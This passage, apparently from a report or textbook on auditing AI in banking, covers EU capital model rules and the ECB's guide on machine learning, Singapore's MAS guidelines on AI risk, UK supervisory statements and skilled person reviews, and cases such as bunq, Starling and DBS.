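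A Dutch case shows that a supervisor also has to prove its objections to a bank's use of data. bunq, an online bank, used data analysis and AI to define a "regular user", for example someone aged 18 to 60 with up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. It assumed that most new customers fitted this profile and asked questions when one did not. In 2019 the Dutch central bank, DNB, ordered bunq to change its checks, partly because it thought that assigning a profile did not establish why a customer wanted an account. On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled for bunq on this point because the anti-money-laundering law requires banks to establish the purpose but does not prescribe a method, according to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*. DNB therefore had to show that bunq's method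 was inadequate. Computable reports that DNB could not explain why a bank had to question business customers directly, or show that bunq learned too little about private customers from data analysis. Holland FinTech adds that a reasoned assumption was acceptable because bunq could still assess the risks of a customer who fitted the profile. DNB did prove other breaches, involving the source of customers' money, the real owners of business customers and checks on politicians, according to its *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022). bunq still faced later action. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) announced a €2.6 million penalty over its monitoring of high-risk customers in 2021 and 2022, to which bunq objected. The AI Act is less favourable to a bank, because a provider has to demonstrate that its high-risk system conforms when an authority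 makes a reasoned request.

### Article 191 and the yearly review of capital models

Banks need capital, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, to absorb losses. They can calculate the minimum capital for their loans from standard percentages or, with their supervisor's permission, from their own models. These internal ratings-based (IRB) models sort borrowers into grades and estimate how likely each is to default and how much the bank would then lose. A model that understates these risks lets the bank hold too little capital, giving the bank a financial reason to prefer optimistic estimates.

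Article 191 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires internal audit, or a comparable independent auditing unit, to review a bank's rating systems and their operations at least once a year. The review covers the work of the credit function, the risk estimates and compliance with all applicable requirements. This gives EU auditors binding law to cite when they find a breach. They are therefore in a stronger position than their US counterparts, whose regulators replaced a list of audit tasks with two general sentences in April 2026.

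Auditors can complete the yearly review without fully auditing every model. The ECB, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, sets out its reading of the law in its guide to internal models, revised in July 2025. Under this reading, auditors make a general risk assessment, draw up a work plan from it and carry out a "deep dive" where they see increased risk (ECB, 2025). A bank could comply while leaving a stable model without detailed testing for several years, so the quality of the risk assessment matters as much as the quality of the tests.

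Internal audit should report directly to the bank's executive board and stay separate from staff who develop, validate or run the models. The guide also recommends as best practice that banks send the supervisor a summary of audit results, action plans and the status of findings. These summaries let supervisors, but not the public, see which fixes are late without waiting for an inspection.

### What the ECB guide adds on machine learning

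The section on machine learning was new in 2025. It applies to models that have many parameters, capture highly non-linear relationships or need large amounts of data. It excludes linear and logistic regression because people can interpret them more easily, whereas US insurance regulators kept generalised linear models in their questionnaire. The exclusion has a limited effect on EU auditors because Article 191 still covers a capital model built with logistic regression.

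The ECB expects the auditors' yearly plan to typically include a deep dive into any model that is highly complex or updates itself. It recommends extra audits outside the plan after unexpected events or new shortcomings. Auditors also need enough expertise and suitable methods. In a regression, an auditor can read the weight of each variable and ask whether it makes economic sense. A model that combines 500 decision trees has no single weight for each variable, so the auditor needs other tests, such as changing one input at a time and recording how the estimate moves.

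Many small updates to a self-updating model can add up to a material change. A bank needs the ECB's permission to make a material change to a capital model, and it may not split the change into smaller ones to avoid this. Suppose a bank's policy treats a change as material if it moves more than 10 per cent of borrowers to a different grade. The model updates itself monthly, and each update moves a different 2 per cent. Each update is well below the limit, but after six months 12 per cent of borrowers have moved. The ECB expects the bank's monitoring to detect this and to prevent the model from making a material change automatically. An auditor should therefore compare the current version with the last approved one, not just with last month's.

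Other parts of the guide tell auditors what evidence to look for:

- **Replication.** The documentation should let someone rebuild the machine-learning component. The bank has to keep the random seeds and sometimes the order of the training records, because some methods give different results when the order changes.
- **Complexity.** The bank should justify a complicated model by what it gains over a simpler one. If a simple model predicts defaults almost as well, the auditor can ask why the bank rejected it.
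- **Explanations.** Staff need to see which factors drive the model overall and which drive a particular estimate. Validators should test the explanation tools at least yearly, since a tool can produce a plausible but wrong account of the model.
- **Versions.** As best practice, the computer system should record model versions and choices so that the bank can reproduce past decisions.

The guide also treats frequent overrides by staff as a sign of a possible problem with the model. Under the guide, banks should measure, where possible, whether human judgement improves the results. Suppose the model estimates a 2 per cent chance of default for each of 2,000 borrowers, and loan officers move 1,000 of them to a riskier grade. If 60 of those 1,000 default, compared with 20 of the other 1,000, the officers identified risk that the model did not capture. If 20 default in each group, the officers'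 changes added no accuracy and may have made loans more expensive.

The ECB is stricter about organisational independence than US regulators now are. It wants large and complex banks to use the most robust arrangement, in which developers and validators report to different senior managers. It also says that extensive use of machine learning may call for stronger separation. In April 2026, the US agencies gave more weight to the rigour of a validation than to reporting lines.

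The guide is not law, as the ECB (2026) stressed in June 2026 when it discontinued about 40 of some 130 supervisory publications as outdated or no longer relevant. The ECB kept the guide, and the revised version still includes the section on machine learning, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models*. Few banks are likely to disregard the guide, because much of it interprets binding rules and banks need the ECB's permission to use their models.

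The ECB generally treats a switch from a largely traditional model to a mostly machine-learning one as a material change. It has also announced a faster procedure for material changes to credit risk models, starting on 1 October. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models*, this procedure lets a bank implement a change shortly after submitting a complete application if its internal control function confirms that the revised model meets the rules and that the bank is ready. If the new model lowers the capital requirement, a supervisory floor limits the reduction until the ECB completes an on-site review. The ECB can still use the ordinary procedure in risky or sensitive cases.

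The new procedure lets the bank act on its own confirmation, which resembles the Federal Reserve's greater reliance on internal auditors. Unlike the Fed's approach, it limits what the bank can gain from being too optimistic, which should reduce the pressure on the staff who sign the confirmation.

### One model with two purposes

Under the AI Act, a system that assesses an individual's creditworthiness for a loan is high-risk, but calculating capital does not by itself make a system high-risk. The same model often serves both purposes, an overlap De Palma and colleagues warn about, because banks are expected under banking law to use their IRB estimates in their own risk management and credit approvals. A bank that builds a model for capital and then uses its scores to refuse applicants has to satisfy both the AI Act and banking law.

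The same error can look different under the capital rules and the AI Act. Suppose the German bank has €1 billion of consumer loans and would lose half of what each defaulting borrower owed. Faulty income data double the model's average estimated probability of default from 2 to 4 per cent. Under the EU formula for ordinary consumer loans, the minimum capital requirement rises from about €52 million to €58 million. Holding more capital than the bank needs does depositors no harm, so an auditor concerned only with solvency might rate the error as minor. But the error seriously harms applicants whom the bank wrongly refused, and the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and data quality apply.

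The ECB warns that a bank may introduce bias when it adapts a capital model for another purpose, for instance by adding variables from social media or online behaviour. If the lending team adds such a variable, the yearly capital audit may cover only the approved version and not the one used for loan decisions. The auditor should first establish whether the bank uses the same version for capital and lending, then test shared elements such as the data once and record the results against each law's criteria.

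A loan model that isn't used to calculate capital may get less scrutiny. De Palma and colleagues observe that banks' validators have so far concentrated on capital models, because regulation requires it, and that second-line oversight of other machine-learning credit models remains limited. They conclude that internal audit is crucial for reducing the remaining risk. Their audit programme checks for unfair discrimination at every stage of a model's life. But an auditor who finds that nobody has validated a loan model should report this and leave the validation to someone else, because internal audit's role is to point out such gaps.

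## Singapore and the United Kingdom: supervisors' reviews and the outside reviews they order

A supervisor can examine AI at several banks and publish the lessons, or order a detailed report on one bank and usually keep it private. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, did the first in 2024 and then wrote guidelines for all financial firms. UK regulators do both. When they order a report on one firm, the outside reviewer gets better access than most firms would grant voluntarily, but no such review is publicly known to have focused on AI.

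### Singapore's 2024 review of banks

In mid-2024 MAS examined how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models. Its December paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), reports that the banks commonly used models built from decision trees. These models detected abnormal market movements, estimated how many borrowers would repay early, and flagged suspicious transactions.

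According to Clifford Chance's *Good Practices for AI Model Risk Management for Singapore Financial Institutions* (2025), the review covered governance, the main risk management systems, the development and deployment of models, generative AI, and AI from outside suppliers. Good practice included keeping a central inventory of the bank's AI. Banks also rated each use by its impact on the bank and its customers, the complexity of the AI, and how much the bank relied on it.

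These ratings determined who checked the model. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* (2024), good practice included independent validation or peer review before deployment. Banks generally kept independent validation for riskier models and used peer review for the rest. A peer reviewer may sit on the same team as the developer, so a model rated too low may get no independent check. Suppose a bank scores each factor from 1 to 3 and averages them. A simple credit model whose results loan officers always review might score 3 for impact and 1 for each of the other two factors. Its average is only 1.7, although a mistake could lead the bank to wrongly refuse someone a loan. An internal auditor should therefore test both the scores and how the bank combines them.

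MAS published good practices without naming the banks or grading them. Another bank can copy what worked, but outsiders can't tell which banks fell short or by how much. MAS has been more open about weaknesses when reporting on other subjects. Its *Information Paper on Complaints Management Practices* (2026) describes both sound practices and areas where firms should improve, based on inspections of how selected banks and insurers handled customers' complaints.

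### From the proposal to the final guidelines

On 13 November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk management, based partly on what it had seen. Its statement, reposted in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), lists four subjects: oversight, risk management systems and policies, controls over the life cycle of an AI system, and the skills and capacity a firm needs. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the guidelines would apply to banks, insurers, capital markets firms and payment companies.

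The proposal included an up-to-date inventory and a risk rating for each use. According to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed Rules Show MAS Is Ready to End Unchecked AI Growth*, firms would also be expected to have high-risk AI independently validated and to keep documentation that would let an auditor reproduce its results. The invented card bank would fail to meet the documentation expectation for the 60 applications that had no log entry.

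While MAS considered the responses, the industry produced more practical guidance. On 20 March 2026 MAS published a handbook by a consortium of 24 organisations, including banks, insurers and capital markets firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* notes that case studies from some of the firms accompany the handbook. On 24 March a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore issued a separate handbook on guardrails for generative AI.

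Under the consortium's handbook, firms should test and review a system before deployment, and plan how they will monitor it and respond if it fails. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* also mentions recording changes so that someone can trace and review them. In the invented loan case, a bank that followed this advice would have recorded the switch from yearly to monthly incomes if it counted a change in a supplier's data as a change to the system. Auditors can use the handbook as a benchmark, though the firms that wrote it had little reason to include anything they could not do themselves.

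MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, which the US banking agencies left out of their April guidance. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations: firms should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage risks from suppliers' AI, and keep their approach in proportion to the risk. According to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), the board and senior managers should set the firm's risk appetite.

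The clearest change after the consultation was to the timetable. MAS had proposed a 12-month transition, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). Under the final version, firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, but have until 7 October 2028 for life cycle controls and capability. Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) mentions only the first date, which could mislead firms planning their work.

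The proposal put inventories and risk ratings under the risk management systems, and testing and independent review under the life cycle controls. If firms follow the same division, they will need to know what AI they have a year before they have to show that someone has checked it. That order is sensible, but firms can't leave all the checking until the second year. If a bank has 12 high-risk models and its one validation team needs six weeks for each, the work takes 72 weeks. The team would have to start by late May 2027, more than four months before the inventory is due.

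MAS reported that respondents strongly supported an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. ASIFMA (2026), an association of securities firms in Asia, wrote that it strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible AI while protecting consumers and financial stability. As with the US guidance, auditors will have to find their precise criteria in the firm's own policy. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on AI agents would be useful.

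Firms remain accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). If MAS asks a bank about a faulty credit model, the bank therefore can't just refer MAS to the supplier.

None of the four main expectations is specific to internal audit, but MAS's 2021 guidelines on technology risk already recommend an IT audit function that gives the board an independent opinion on controls and audits more critical systems more often. Breaching an MAS guideline is not an offence, though how closely a firm follows one can affect MAS's rating of the firm's overall risk. Singapore's guidelines are therefore firmer than the 2026 US guidance, under which non-compliance does not by itself lead to supervisory criticism.

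### SS1/23 and internal auditors at UK banks

The UK has two main financial regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers. In May 2023 the PRA published SS1/23, a supervisory statement on model risk that took effect a year later. It applies only to UK banks, building societies and major investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and it covers all the models these firms use, including those for lending.

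The PRA's statement sets out five principles, covering the identification and rating of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. When banks rate a model's complexity, they may consider how easily people can interpret the model and whether its data or design could introduce bias. One senior manager is accountable for the whole framework, so an auditor who finds an overdue fix knows whom to ask about it.

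Internal audit should periodically assess the framework as a whole and each stage of a model's life, then report to the board and the relevant committees. The auditors should independently verify that:

- the bank's policies are comprehensive enough to identify and manage model risk
- controls and validation are adequate for the level of risk
- validators have the experience, standing and incentives to be critical
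- model owners and risk staff follow the policies.

US auditors had a similar list until April 2026. The third item raises questions that an auditor can't answer from a validation report, such as whether a validator's bonus depends on how quickly the lending team launches its models.

The UK definition of a model is broader than the current US one, because it does not require a method to be complex. Banks should also consider applying relevant parts of the framework to complex rules that are not models but materially affect business decisions. A long set of knockout rules like Earnest's might count as complex, especially if the rules interact, though a single 8 per cent cut-off would hardly do so. A UK auditor would therefore have a better reason than a US one to ask for such a set of rules to be included in the inventory.

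Under SS1/23, a bank should also report to its audit committee at least once a year on how well it manages model risk in financial reporting. The outside auditor of the accounts should have this report in time to plan the audit. If the report shows that validators have a backlog of loan-loss models, for example, the auditor can plan to test those models directly.

Banks had to assess themselves against the principles, prepare plans to close any gaps, and update the assessment every year. Internal auditors can use the assessment as a starting point by taking five items that managers marked as complete and asking for the evidence.

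### Skilled person reviews

Under section 166, the FCA or the PRA can obtain a report on almost any aspect of a firm's regulated business from a "skilled person", usually an accounting firm, a consultancy or a law firm. A review can diagnose a problem, monitor a risk, prevent harm or check a repair. It normally proceeds as follows:

1. The regulator tells the firm what concerns it have raised and issues a notice with the scope and timetable.
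2. Either the firm hires a skilled person whom the regulator has nominated or approved, or the regulator appoints one directly.
3. The skilled person examines records, interviews staff and tests the firm's controls or past decisions.
4. The firm can comment on factual mistakes in a draft.
5. The regulator receives the final report and decides what the firm has to do. The firm normally gets a copy.

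The firm pays for the outside review, whether it hires the reviewer itself or the regulator appoints one directly and recovers the cost from the firm.

The firm pays the skilled person, but the contract must let them speak to the regulator and report serious problems without the firm's permission. The FCA can also ask for source data, working papers and any drafts the firm has seen, which makes it harder for the firm to get an awkward conclusion softened without the regulator noticing. However, most skilled persons also sell services to banks and may hope for more work from the same client. Regulators therefore have to consider conflicts of interest before they approve a skilled person, and they have more control when they make the appointment themselves.

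A skilled person's access to suppliers is particularly useful in a review of AI. Anyone who provides or has provided the firm with services related to the matter under review must give the skilled person reasonable assistance, and a court can enforce this duty. An internal auditor usually has only the rights in the supplier's contract. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, a third of firms' AI uses came from third parties, and 46 per cent of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used. At many of these firms, some of the evidence an auditor needs is therefore probably held outside the firm.

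UK law generally protects legal advice from compulsory disclosure, so a firm might not have to hand over a test that its lawyers commissioned. A duty to assist may also be hard to enforce quickly against a supplier with no presence in the UK.

The FCA generally orders several dozen reviews a year and the PRA fewer. The cost ranges from tens of thousands of pounds for a narrow question to several million for a large examination of past cases. Regulators publish totals by broad subject, such as financial crime or governance, not by technology, so a review of fraud controls could have included an AI model without outsiders knowing.

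The law restricts what regulators may disclose about firms, so they rarely publish the reports. One exception is the review of how Royal Bank of Scotland treated struggling small businesses, which the FCA commissioned in 2014. The FCA published a summary in 2017, and Parliament's Treasury Committee published the full report in February 2018, after it had leaked.

Suppose the invented lender is British and self-employed applicants complain to the FCA. The FCA could order a skilled person's review of every refusal since April. The skilled person would get the data supplier's notice about monthly incomes, rerun the refused applications through the AI system with correct figures, and count how many applicants should have received a loan. If 600 of 9,000 refusals were wrong, the FCA could ask the lender to contact those 600 people, and later check whether it had. An internal auditor could do most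 of this work, but would find it harder to persuade outsiders that the count was complete.

### UK rules on AI and Parliament's criticism

The FCA applies its existing rules to AI and has no plans for separate ones. The most important existing rules are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and those that make senior managers personally accountable. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which contains examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work, its contacts with industry and its AI testing schemes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the publication's purpose as helping firms apply the existing framework.

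In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI, which it said risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers are accountable for. It also wanted stress tests for shocks involving AI, and direct oversight of the most important AI and cloud suppliers.

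The FCA argues that existing rules already cover the harm, whatever technology causes it, and do not go out of date with each new model. A lender that turns away customers because of a data fault has a problem under the Consumer Duty whether the fault is in a spreadsheet or a neural network. The committee's criticism is stronger on evidence, because "good outcomes" is a broad criterion and two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a lender with a 12-point gap in approval rates meets it. Published examples help because an auditor can compare them with the bank's practice, but a bank that departs from an example has not necessarily broken a rule.

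The examples will probably be most useful where they include poor practice. If a regulator describes a bank that let staff approve an AI system's recommendations without seeing the underlying documents, an auditor at another firm can watch how staff there approve recommendations.

### The Financial Stability Board's twelve sound practices

A bank with offices in Singapore, London and New York has to explain the same AI system to three sets of supervisors. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from major economies, consulted in June 2026 on twelve sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. The FSB can't impose these practices on a bank, so they would influence an audit mainly if national supervisors used them to set their own expectations or the bank wrote them into its policy.

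Industry wanted freedom to choose its methods. The Cyber Risk Institute's response favoured testing, monitoring and documentation over exact explanations of complex models. Under this approach, independent review would depend more on whether reviewers can repeat the firm's tests than on whether they can follow every step inside the model.

The multinational bank could use a shared set of practices to avoid repeating work. Its auditors might test the inventory once, then report the result against each supervisor's expectations. They would still need separate conclusions, since a gap in the inventory could depart from the PRA's expectations in London but breach only the bank's own policy in New York.

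### Reviewing many firms or one

The two routes differ in almost every respect that matters to an audit:

| | Supervisor's review of several firms | Skilled person review |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The supervisor's staff | An outside auditor whom the regulator approves or appoints |
| Who pays | The supervisor, usually from fees on the whole industry | The firm under review |
| Depth | A comparison of practices, often with limited testing | Detailed testing of the questions in the notice |
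| Who sees the results | Each firm may get private feedback; everyone can read the general lessons | The regulator and the firm |
| Main weakness | It can miss a fault at a particular firm | Other firms learn little from it |

Suppose a country has 40 banks, and ten of them do not revalidate their models when a data source changes. A supervisor who visits six banks at random has about an 85 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. If only one bank has a particular fault, the chance of visiting it is 15 per cent, and the supervisor may miss the fault even during a visit. Reviews of several firms are therefore better at finding common weaknesses than unusual ones. Supervisors can improve on random selection by visiting the banks with the most complaints or the heaviest use of AI, but the results are then less representative of the average bank.

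A serious fault can survive a supervisor's review, as happened in a British case that involved automated software but was not reported as an AI failure. In 2021 the FCA examined controls against financial crime at a group of newer, mostly digital banks, and in 2022 it published general findings without naming the banks. It had serious concerns about one, Starling, which agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers. In January 2023 Starling discovered that since 2017 its automated system had been checking customers against only a fraction of the official list of people under financial sanctions. In 2024 the FCA fined the bank £29 million, partly for this fault and partly for breaking the agreement. An auditor could have found the fault by entering names from every part of the list in a test system and seeing which ones caused an alert.

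Singapore also orders reviews of individual banks. After repeated failures of DBS's digital services in 2023, MAS told the bank to hire an independent third party to examine them. The reviewer found shortcomings in system resilience, incident management, change management and oversight of technology risk. MAS barred DBS from making non-essential IT changes for six months. It published only an outline of the findings, but other banks learned from it which controls to check in their own systems.

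A supervisor could do the same for AI by reviewing several banks, ordering detailed reports on those with the most serious gaps, and then publishing the causes without confidential data. Other lenders could learn from the invented loan case without the bank's name or source code, as long as they knew that a supplier had changed the meaning of an income field, that its notice never reached the validators, and which test exposed the error.
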